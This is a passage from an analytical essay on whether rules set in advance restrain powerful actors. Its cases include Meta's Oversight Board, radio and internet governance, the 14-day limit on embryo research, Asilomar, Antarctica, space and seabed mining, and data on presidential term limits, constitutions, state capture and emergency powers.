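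The board could overturn Meta's decision on a post, but it had no power to restore a programme or veto a policy. It did not object to the January changes at first, and Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* criticises it for welcoming the company's renewed emphasis on free speech. In April it was more critical. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* summarises eleven rulings, the first to comment on the changes, which the board described as "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The board ordered Meta to take down several posts, including three that supported violence during riots in Britain in 2024. It also made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess how the new rules affect human rights. The changes did not affect the outcome of any of the eleven cases.

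The Oversight Board could not publish a full opinion on community notes until Meta requested one in November 2025. Jahangir's *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (2026) reports that the board advised Meta to delay or avoid using the notes in repressive countries, in conflict zones and before major elections, but did not tell it to halt. In September 2026 Meta began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Venezuela and Nicaragua. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* notes that the company hoped to make fact-checking there unnecessary. The Oversight Board (2026) answered that it was still waiting for the first report it had requested on how Meta would judge each country's risks.

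Meta has been reducing its support for the Oversight Board. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. It cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, referred fewer cases to it, and told members that it might stop paying after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. In May it added $13 million to keep the board running through 2028. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take it back if it dislikes a ruling, according to Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Meta can decline to add more. The board has looked for other clients, but Meta had not agreed to this by April 2026, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

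AI is also taking over more of the moderation that the board reviews. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) summarises accounts from Meta employees, who describe moderation teams cut to a half or a third of their former size. They say that the AI systems often misread context, especially in languages other than English, and that users struggle to reach a person who can correct a mistake. Meta replies that its newest systems make 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers. The board decides only a few dozen cases a year, so it can correct only a tiny share of errors made at this scale. Its advice on procedure therefore matters more than its rulings, but unlike the rulings, that advice does not bind Meta. In October 2026 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for removing an American protest movement's account before the midterm elections and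 for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during his campaign. It added that Meta had still not published the measures of how well it protects elections that the board requested after Brazil's 2022 election.

A public regulator recently made Meta commit to the kind of change the board could only recommend. In June 2026 the board urged Meta to give clearer explanations and more effective appeals to people whose accounts it disables. *Meta vereinfacht Melden mutmaßlich illegaler Inhalte für Nutzer* (Kirby, 2026) reports that on 30 November the European Commission announced Meta's promise to simplify how users in the European Union report illegal content and to improve its internal complaints system. The Commission made the promises binding and gave Meta four months to keep them, according to tv3.lt's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES*.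 Reporting a post had taken as many as twenty clicks. The Commission's success was narrow and slow, since the law behind it dates from 2022, but Meta could not end the matter by declining to refer a case or by withholding funding.

### When strong countries need weak ones

The American political scientist Stephen Krasner compared four areas of international communications in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Many scholars at the time explained international institutions as solutions to a shared problem, such as a lack of information about what others were doing. Krasner argued that countries usually knew which outcomes they all wanted to avoid but disagreed about which of the better ones to choose, and that relative power mostly settled the disagreement.

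No common rules developed for broadcasting across borders or photographing other countries from satellites. Many governments wanted a right to refuse foreign broadcasts, or to consent before anyone photographed their territory. The countries with the transmitters and satellites disagreed and did not need anyone's permission, so they went ahead. Countries did agree on rules for dividing up radio frequencies and connecting telephone networks, because one country acting alone could not get what it wanted. An international call needs a telephone company at the other end, and a powerful transmitter is little use if a neighbour broadcasts on the same frequency.

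Suppose two countries share a band of frequencies worth 100 and must agree on how to divide it. If they fail, both transmit anyway and interference spoils part of the band. If the strong country's equipment could still get 60 out of the band, it won't accept less than 60, so the weak country can get at most 40. If interference would leave the strong country with only 10, an equal split is possible. The weak country has more leverage in the second case, even though it is no richer or better armed, because its refusal to cooperate does more damage.

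Developing countries used such leverage over frequencies from the 1970s. The existing practice, like the Illinois court's rule, favoured whoever used a frequency first, and developing countries feared that rich countries would occupy the best frequencies and satellite positions before they could afford to use them. They had de jure power in the International Telecommunication Union because each country has one vote and they were the majority. This power counted because the rich countries could not easily leave the union, since they needed the other members to respect their frequencies. By the late 1980s the union had reserved satellite positions and frequencies for every member.

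Krasner concluded that new technology often started these disputes by changing who had power, and that older institutions did little to restrain the countries that gained it. He still saw some use in institutions, because every country would have been worse off without common rules on frequencies. Four cases chosen from one field cannot show how often power prevails elsewhere. But his comparison leads to a prediction that people can check beforehand, by asking what the strong party would lose if everyone else stopped cooperating. Meta would lose little if its Oversight Board closed, while the United States stood to lose a good deal if other countries built a separate root for the internet.

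### Institutions as the means of capture

The Radio Commission served the established stations from its first months, whereas capture usually suggests an institution that starts well and later goes wrong. It could do so because it controlled entry, one of the benefits that Stigler thought industries sought from regulation. Hoover had also turned newcomers away until the 1926 rulings, but he lacked the legal authority that the Act then gave to a federal agency. The industry had asked for this. Hazlett recounts that at Hoover's 1925 conference, the broadcasters' association proposed a test of public convenience and necessity, with "due consideration" for existing stations.

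The stations' influence over their regulator had limits. In 1941 the Federal Communications Commission, which had replaced the Radio Commission in 1934, issued rules against the contracts by which the national networks controlled local stations. It relied on the same vague "public interest" standard that friendlier regulators had used to favour the largest broadcasters, and Moss and Fein stress that this let it act without first proving a breach of competition law. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943, and NBC sold one of its two networks, which became ABC.

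The Oversight Board cannot protect Meta from competitors, so there is less to gain from capturing it. It could still serve Meta's interests by making the company's power look more acceptable or by persuading legislators that they need not act. If preventing legislation was part of its purpose, it failed in Europe, where the Digital Services Act became law two years after the board began work. The board also rules against Meta often enough that "captured" is a poor description. Its main weakness is that Meta decided in advance which questions the board could make binding rulings on.

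ICANN came closer to capture in 2019. It depends largely on fees from the companies that sell and manage domain names. That June it lifted the limit on what the manager of .org could charge, although almost all of the more than three thousand public comments opposed the change. In November the non-profit Internet Society agreed to sell the manager of .org to a new investment firm for $1.135 billion, and a former chief executive of ICANN was advising the buyer. Charities, which use .org more than anyone, protested that the deal would raise the prices they paid. In April 2020 California's attorney general, whose office supervises the state's non-profit corporations, urged ICANN to refuse consent. Two weeks later ICANN's board blocked the sale.

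## Embryo research, gene splicing, Antarctica, space and the seabed

The rules for radio, internet addresses and social media came after private parties had taken control. Governments and scientists set limits earlier for human embryos, gene splicing, Antarctica, the Moon and the deep seabed. Some of these limits were in force decades before anyone could break them, so these cases are the best candidates for successful preemption. They also allow a harder test, because a few of the limits have since become burdensome to obey.

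### Human embryos in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. The Medical Research Council, a public funding body, had turned down a grant application from her doctors, Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, in 1971, but they found money elsewhere. No British law then covered what a clinic or laboratory could do with an embryo. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee reported in 1984 and recommended a statutory authority to license both treatment and research, according to AIM25, an archive catalogue.

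The membership list in the Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) includes doctors and scientists. Cavaliere's *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (2017) describes how the members looked for a compromise because they could not agree on an embryo's moral status. They considered ending research on the fifth day after fertilisation, when an embryo starts to implant in the womb, or on the eleventh, when implantation ends. The embryologist Anne McLaren proposed the fourteenth. Around then, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, the precursor of the brain and spinal cord, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members refused to endorse the committee's recommendations on research. Critics on both sides called the number arbitrary, since nobody could find a moral difference between day 13 and day 15. But a fixed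 number of days makes a breach easy to recognise, so the rule is easier to enforce.

The limit barely restricted researchers at the time, because until 2016 they could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for only about seven days. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* reports that an American ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979, when fourteen days seemed more than enough. *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022), a discussion paper from the present regulator, the HFEA, calls the original limit "in one sense theoretical". Scientists were behind a kind of veil of uncertainty, since nobody could yet describe the experiments they were giving up.

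Parliament came close to banning embryo research. In the autumn of 1984, most speakers in both houses opposed the research (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011, *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*). That December, the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient (Progress Educational Trust, *How did we get here*). The Commons supported the bill by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985, but it ran out of parliamentary time.

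The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded a Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. Theodosiou and Johnson quote an internal memo from the previous November, in which a council official wrote that the minister responsible for health was worried about pressure for a moratorium and might ask for voluntary regulation. The authority had no legal powers and cost £82,000 in its first year, according to Hansard (1986). The Spectator (1986) complained that the two bodies had "rushed" into a "legislative vacuum". They were exercising ad hoc power, though they used it to restrain their own profession.

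Voluntary licensing also gave researchers time to change legislators' minds. The Scientist's *UK embryo research law is now in embryo* reported that the government planned to let MPs choose between licensed research and an effective ban. Researchers argued that their work would help parents avoid passing on genetic diseases, and opponents demanded evidence. Theodosiou and Johnson find little serious interest in testing human embryos for disease before 1986, and conclude that this political challenge helped bring the tests about. In April 1990 a London team announced the first pregnancy from a tested embryo. Five days later MPs voted for research by 364 to 193. The researchers had campaigned over a law meant to constrain them, but their case rested on a real medical benefit, and the Act made unlicensed research a crime, which the voluntary authority could not have done.

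The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began work in 1991. It licenses and inspects clinics and can withdraw their licences, according to *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland*. For research, the ethics statement in *MICA*, a study of gene activity in early embryos, lists independent peer review, two HFEA committees, inspections and a commitment to stop each embryo's development before day 14. The 1990 Act also covered techniques invented later, so embryo gene editing did not open a governance gap. When the London biologist Kathy Niakan wanted to edit the genes of embryos in 2015, she already needed an HFEA licence, and the law already prohibited transferring the edited embryos to a womb, according to *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats*.

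The 14-day limit began to matter in 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for twelve or thirteen days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, reports that scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because their methods fail. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, but only Parliament can change the law and it has not done so. Even the HFEA's chief executive accepts, in *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, that an experiment should not be allowed just because it is possible. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Dutch Health Council had also recommended 28 days. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Dutch Senate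 voted 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research, but that the new law keeps the 14-day limit.

British researchers have thus obeyed the limit for the ten years in which it has restricted their work. The limit preempted research beyond 14 days, but regulation did not preempt IVF itself, which clinics had offered for years before anyone licensed them. Nor did the limit restrain the strongest party, since Parliament was always stronger than the embryologists, who need laboratories, funding and donated embryos.

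The Act also has gaps. It does not cover embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells and which increasingly resemble real embryos. These are covered only by a voluntary code from 2024. The HFEA also has little power over the unproven extras that clinics sell alongside IVF. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* notes that 70 per cent of patients pay privately, so clinics have a lot to gain from selling these extras.

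### The pause on gene splicing

American biologists had restrained themselves a decade before the British did. In 1973 they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another and grow the result in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments. The group worried about giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and about joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

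About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume gene-splicing experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. An institution that broke them could lose its federal grants.

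The NIH could only invite companies to follow its guidelines. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a secure laboratory, halted the riskier experiments. The next year the council, which had no special expertise, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including private firms.

Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that scientists acted to keep legislators from taking control. The evidence for this is good. The organisers of Asilomar limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Berg warned the participants that if their recommendations looked self-serving, others might impose standards on them. William Allen had given the railway managers similar advice in 1883. When Congress considered about a dozen bills in 1977, many scientists lobbied against them, and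 none became law.

But scientists with this motive could also have been sincerely concerned about safety, and the rules did restrict their work. They put off experiments that could have made their careers, and some waited years for suitable laboratories. The threat of legislation may even explain why they made the rules so strict.

It is harder to tell whether the guidelines would have held against large profits. The NIH began to relax them in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. This was reasonable, because new evidence suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria were less dangerous than people had feared. But scientists first made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the biotechnology company Genentech went public in 1980, so the strict rules never blocked large profits for long.

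### Antarctica's frozen claims

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. These nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959.

The Antarctic Treaty leaves territorial claims unresolved. Under Article IV, a country that signs neither gives up its own claim nor recognises anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new one. Because building a base could no longer support a claim in law, governments lost one of their main reasons to race for territory. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and its leading members can inspect each other's stations at any time.

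These rules have held for more than sixty years. Britain and Argentina stayed in the treaty even after fighting a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. In 1991 the members agreed to ban mining, after Australia and France refused to join an agreement that would have licensed it. From 2048 any member with a vote can request a review of the ban, but lifting it would still require broad agreement. The ban is a clear case of preemption, since nobody had mined Antarctica. It has also been easy to obey, because thick ice covers most of the rock and no mine there would make money.

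Fishing is a better test, because fish from the Southern Ocean sell for high prices. Treaty members had negotiated a convention on marine life in 1980, but in the mid-1990s unlicensed boats probably caught more Patagonian toothfish there than licensed ones. From 2000 members required documents tracing each catch, which made illegal fish harder to sell in the main markets, and illegal fishing fell. The members have had less success where they disagree. They decide by consensus, and China and Russia have repeatedly blocked proposals for new marine reserves.

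### Owning a piece of the Moon

The American and Soviet governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, before anyone knew which country would reach the Moon first. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Americans landed two and a half years later. Congress declared that the flag they planted was not a territorial claim, although no other country could have reached the Moon to contest one.

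The treaty leaves open whether a company may own what it digs up. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have placed mining under an international regime, but none of the three countries that have launched their own astronauts joined it. In 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, but said this was not a claim of sovereignty. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

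The United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords in 2020. These non-binding principles affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". About sixty countries had signed by early 2026, but China and Russia had not.

Defenders of this reading compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a boat owns its catch even though no country owns the ocean. The comparison is weaker when good sites are scarce. Ice that could supply water and fuel probably lies in a limited number of craters near the Moon's poles. The accords provide for "safety zones" around each operation, which others should enter only after consulting the operator. A company working the best crater could in practice keep rivals out without any country claiming the crater. The accords require these zones to be temporary and to respect free access, but nobody has had to apply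 those conditions on the Moon.

The ban on claiming territory has therefore held, but the strongest space power has chosen the reading of Article II that suits its companies and then gathered support for it. Its critics have little to bargain with, because a company can land on the Moon without their help. A United Nations working group is due to propose principles on space resources in 2027. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should start designing institutions now, including a legal framework for property claims in space, before very fast technological progress sets off a race for space resources.

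### The seabed regime and the American exit

Nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the Pacific floor, outside any country's waters. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared such minerals the "common heritage of mankind". The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for an International Seabed Authority, which would license mining and share the proceeds. The convention's original terms would have limited output and required mining companies to sell their technology to the Authority's own mining enterprise. The United States, which had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, refused to sign.

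By the early 1990s enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force, but most were developing countries without the money or technology to mine. In 1994 governments agreed to drop the compulsory sale of technology and the limits on output. They also gave industrial countries enough weight in the Authority's council to block decisions, and reserved a seat for the United States. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate never approved the treaty. Metal prices had fallen and nobody was mining, so the nodules were worth little when the developing countries made these concessions. Even with so little at stake, the original rules did not survive, because they were of little use without the countries that had the ships.

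The Authority, whose area covers about 54 per cent of the world's oceans according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), has still not finished its rules for commercial mining. The law firm adds that the United States had treated the treaty as a statement of customary law, although it is not a party. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law. Within days, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries had obtained exploration contracts from the Authority, applied to the United States. The United States holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), but the Authority rejects this view.

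The American process has since moved quickly. It relies on regulations from 1981 and 1989, according to Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026), but officials now review exploration and commercial mining together. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports that the area in The Metals Company's mining application has grown from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. In May 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) certified the company's application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reports that a second firm, Deep Sea Minerals, had cleared an early stage of review by June. In November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on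 its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

US law still requires environmental reviews and public comment, and opponents can go to court. Two conservation groups sued in September, arguing that NOAA had certified an exploration application without publishing the documents behind it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). But American officials are licensing the use of a seabed that most other countries regard as common property. Although the Authority was ready decades before the first mine, the United States, the strongest country, is bypassing it through its own institution.

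### What made the rules hold

The five cases differ in how much a party could gain by breaking the rules, how many parties could do it, how easily others would notice, and what a regulator could withhold in response.

| Case | Value at stake | Capable actors | Visibility of breaches | What a regulator can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British embryo research | Moderate and rising | A small number of laboratories | Low without inspections | A licence |
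| Gene splicing in the 1970s | Low at first, then large | Many laboratories | Low until someone publishes | Federal grants, but not private money |
| Antarctica | Low on land, high for some fish | Twelve countries at first, more now | High on land, low at sea | Little on land, but access to markets for fish |
| Space resources | Low so far | Two countries in 1967, more now | Fairly high | Almost nothing |
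| Deep seabed | Uncertain, possibly large | A few companies and their governments | High | Internationally recognised mining rights |

A simple inequality shows how these factors work together. Suppose a party would gain *g* by breaking a rule and lose *L* if others noticed and responded, which they would do with probability *q*. If it cares only about this gain and loss, it obeys as long as

*g* ≤ *qL*.

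If *L* is 50 and *q* is 0.4, the rule holds until the gain exceeds 20. Inspections that raise *q* to 0.8 double that limit to 40. But if *L* is zero, the rule fails against any gain, no matter how visible the breach is.

The seabed case is close to that extreme. The American applications are public, so no surveillance is needed to detect them. The convention forbids its roughly 170 members to recognise mining rights acquired outside it, and they could refuse to buy or process the metal. They have not yet had to decide, because no company has begun commercial mining. If enough of them refused, *L* could become large, as it did for illegal toothfish.

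Secrecy matters more in biology. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that he had edited two embryos and that the girls had already been born. He received a three-year prison sentence, but too late to prevent the experiment. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about seventy countries prohibit such editing and that newer techniques can edit embryos far more precisely. If safe editing becomes possible, *g* will rise for clinics and parents in all of those countries.

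Monitoring is easier when few actors are capable of an activity, but that was not enough to preserve the seabed rules, and the pause on gene splicing was observed even though it covered many laboratories. Whether a regulator can withhold something that is unavailable elsewhere explains the outcomes better. The Medical Research Council could not stop Edwards and Steptoe by refusing them a grant, because they could get money elsewhere. The NIH had the same weakness with companies. A British laboratory, however, cannot replace an HFEA licence without leaving the country. The United States can issue its own seabed licences, so a refusal by the Authority is a much smaller obstacle to it.

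British embryo research is the main exception to the idea that rules hold only while little is at stake. Even there, the temptation to break the rules has been modest compared with an arms race, and the state was enforcing its law on scientists. The treaties on Antarctica and space did restrain the strongest countries, but mostly from things they had little reason to do. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of the four factors, especially since stakes rose just as other conditions changed. They still give little reason to hope that an early rule will restrain a powerful state once it has much to gain from breaking it, unless others can impose serious consequences.

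A rule can also work by reducing *g*. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty does this by making a new base useless as evidence of ownership. This approach works better for legal claims than for minerals, because seabed nickel is just as useful in a battery whether or not other countries accept that the miner had a right to it.

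## Statistics on written limits, sudden transitions and emergencies

A handful of treaties is too few to show how often written limits hold, so researchers have counted hundreds of cases in which presidents reached the end of their terms, countries replaced their constitutions, firms bought laws or governments declared emergencies. These political and economic events bear on new technologies only by analogy. Like the Black Death, though, they test the pessimistic view, because many countries faced similar pressure at about the same time, and the results varied enormously.

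### Presidents at the end of their terms

A president whose last permitted term is ending usually commands the army and controls many appointments, so a term limit restrains someone whom observers could have identified beforehand as the strongest party. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president reached a term limit. Presidents tried to get round the limit on 60 of these occasions and succeeded on 40. The paper gives the share who tried as about one-third, though 60 of 234 is 26 per cent. Outside the strongest democracies, it puts the share at about half.

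None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. They all looked for a method they could present as lawful.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

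Twelve of the fifteen failed amendments ran into unexpected resistance, mostly from the public. In Malawi, President Bakili Muluzi bribed politicians and banned some public gatherings, but in July 2002 his bill to abolish term limits fell three votes short in parliament. Churches, students, foreign donors and eventually business leaders opposed him, and a milder bill allowing one extra term never came to a vote. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré seemed to have enough votes in 2014 to extend his 27 years in power, but crowds burned the parliament building and the army forced him to resign. In Rwanda, by contrast, Paul Kagame met almost no opposition, and about 3.6 million of the country's six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let him run again.

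Colombia's constitutional court was the only national court in the survey to stop a president from evading term limits, when it barred Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Courts helped the president in 30 per cent of the successful evasions.

This pattern fits Weingast's game, in which a limit holds when people resist violations together. Anyone can count a president's terms, and an amendment to the term limit gives opponents a public event to organise against. A rule about a new technology may offer neither advantage if only specialists can tell when somebody has broken it.

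The evidence about resistance is somewhat weaker than it looks. When a president made no formal proposal, Versteeg and colleagues considered whether the idea had caused unrest before they counted it as an attempt. Plans dropped without unrest are therefore more likely to be missing from the data, although the researchers say that only a few cases required such judgements. Presidents who expect to lose also tend not to try, so the two-thirds success rate partly reflects how well presidents judge their chances.

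### Countries that choose limits

It is even harder to tell whether the limits themselves make presidents leave. Countries that adopt limits may already have strong opposition parties, or politicians who are used to taking turns, and these may be why the limits hold. American presidents followed George Washington's example and left after two terms for well over a century before the constitution required it.

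Suppose presidents overstay 10 per cent of the time in 50 countries with well-organised publics and 50 per cent of the time in 50 countries without them, whether or not the constitution limits their terms. If 40 of the well-organised countries and 10 of the others adopt term limits, presidents overstay in 18 per cent of the countries with limits and 42 per cent of those without. Comparing these rates would make term limits look very effective, even though they have no effect in this example.

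One partial remedy is to compare the same country before and after it adopts a rule. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg did this for constitutional rights in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), using several decades of data from around the world. They also compared countries with and without each right, controlling for other differences between them. Linos (2021) reviews their results in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*. Governments found it harder to violate freedom of religion, the right to unionise and the right to form political parties once these were in the constitution. Individual rights, such as freedom from torture, showed no comparable benefit.

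Chilton and Versteeg attribute the difference to who can defend each right. A union or a church offers its members something they value, so it already has money, leaders and supporters it can call on when the government attacks it. People who might one day be tortured have no such organisation. Chilton and Versteeg compare a constitutional right to a speed bump, which slows a government down and gives opponents time to act. They argue that this does not depend on democracy or independent courts.

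The comparison over time does not fully remove the selection problem. A country might add a right to unionise just as its unions are becoming powerful. Their strength could then explain both the new right and the better treatment. The classification of rights is also open to dispute. Newspapers defend free speech and hospitals defend the right to health, but Chilton and Versteeg count both rights as individual because these organisations lack the members, means or incentives of a union.

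Linos looked for the same pattern early in the Covid-19 pandemic and found religious and union rights somewhat less threatened than free movement and education. This is a weak test, because an infectious disease gives governments an obvious reason to restrict travel and close schools. Still, the theory suggests that people designing early rules should give a right to a body that can defend it.

### How long constitutions last

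A limit written in advance must also last until someone wants to break it. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified 792 constitutions that independent countries had adopted since 1789. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. They estimated that more than half of all constitutions last less than twenty years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), puts the median lifespan at nineteen years.

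The average lifespan of constitutions varies widely by region. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, a typical constitution lasts about 10 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America, 19 in Asia and 32 in western Europe. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, a constitution with an expected life of 10 years would have about a 40 per cent chance of being replaced within five years, compared with about 15 per cent for one with an expected life of 32 years. Brian Christopher Jones, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, later found a mean of 43 years for western Europe, the United States and Canada combined.

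Elkins and his colleagues trace most constitutional replacements to leaders who want more power than the constitution allows. A war or economic crisis gives leaders more to lose by obeying the old limits, and may bring in a new leader who never agreed to them. A leader is less likely to overthrow the constitution if others will enforce it or if adapting it is easier. The data broadly support this account. Crises shorten constitutions' lives, while a legitimate adoption process and a flexible amendment procedure lengthen them. The researchers estimate that good design can add decades to a constitution's life.

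But a constitution can last a long time without its limits holding. Amendment was also the most common way to evade term limits, so a flexible constitution may survive because presidents can rewrite the part that constrains them. A country can also adopt a new constitution without redistributing power. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards while its government, by the researchers' measure, remained consistently authoritarian. Conversely, Colombia went through several changes of regime under one constitution.

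However, a constitution can outlast a large shift in power, at least for a time. Countries adopted a new constitution within three years of about half of all transitions towards democracy and about a third of those towards authoritarian rule.

### Firms that bought laws

The end of communism was closer to a rapid technological transition. Governments privatised whole economies within a few years, often before they had working courts or competition laws. Hoff and Stiglitz's model suggests why some new owners did not demand such laws, and surveys of firms show that some bought favourable ones instead.

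*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) draws on a 1999 survey of more than three thousand firms in 22 post-communist countries. It distinguishes three ways firms deal with officials: state capture is paying them to shape laws and regulations, administrative corruption is paying them to bend existing rules, and influence is shaping the rules without paying. Because managers seldom admit to bribery, the survey asked what "firms like yours" did, and how much other firms' purchases of parliamentary votes, decrees and court rulings affected the respondent's own business.

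Averaged over the different kinds of these purchases, the share of firms affected ranged from 41 per cent in Azerbaijan to 7 per cent in Hungary, with Russia at 32 per cent and Estonia at 10 per cent. These countries all left communism within a few years of each other. Their starting points differed, since Hungary had allowed more private business before 1989 and could hope to join the European Union. Even so, the range is hard to reconcile with the idea that sudden privatisation always lets the richest firms write the rules.

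In the high-capture countries, where many firms paid to shape the rules, the firms that did so grew faster than their competitors and obtained better protection for their property. Other firms there grew more slowly and felt less secure. Petty bribery brought firms no comparable benefit. These are correlations from a single survey, so some of the firms that paid to shape the rules may have been growing quickly for other reasons. The World Bank's *State Capture Analysis*, a guide to measuring state capture, cautions that evidence of its economic costs is still limited.

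The firms that bought laws were often not the strongest at the start. Large, older firms had inherited ties to the state and could get what they wanted without paying. Newer firms paid officials for advantages that established firms already had, and for legal protection that the state did not provide to everyone. A firm's strength in 1990 therefore only partly predicted whether it would write the rules.

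Low capture was not always a sign of good institutions. Uzbekistan and Belarus also scored below 10 per cent, probably because their governments left private firms little power and perhaps because managers were afraid to answer honestly. Capture tended to be worst in countries that had only partly freed their economies and politics, where private wealth had grown but competition and public scrutiny were still weak.

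State capture was not necessarily permanent. Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* quotes Vladimir Putin telling Russia's business leaders in July 2000 that "you have yourselves formed this very state". In the following years, his government drove several of them into exile or prison. They lost their control over the state to a stronger president, and Russian courts gained little independence.

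### Emergency powers before and after Covid-19

Emergency provisions are an attempt to write the rules for a governance gap in advance. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a book chapter by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, about 90 per cent of constitutions specify who may declare an emergency, when, and what extra powers follow. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014.

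Most declarations of emergency appear to have been lawful. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, or 13 per cent, unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own rules. The overall figure is mildly encouraging, since an emergency gives a government its best excuse to break the law, but a government can also do a great deal of harm within the law.

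Covid-19 confronted nearly every government with the same kind of shock at once. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency because of it, and at least 125 eventually did. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) covers just under fifty countries. Fourteen of them made no declaration, nineteen declared an emergency under an ordinary statute, and five did so under the constitution. Some governments that declared no emergency still ruled by decree, so the absence of a declaration does not prove restraint.

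The emergencies also varied widely in length. New Zealand ended its state of national emergency after seven weeks, though it kept many restrictions under other laws. The American national emergency lasted from March 2020 until April 2023. In May 2022, as its pandemic emergency was about to expire, Hungary's government declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine and continued to govern by decree. Proposals to use a crisis to introduce AI rules have to account for governments that would rather prolong the crisis.

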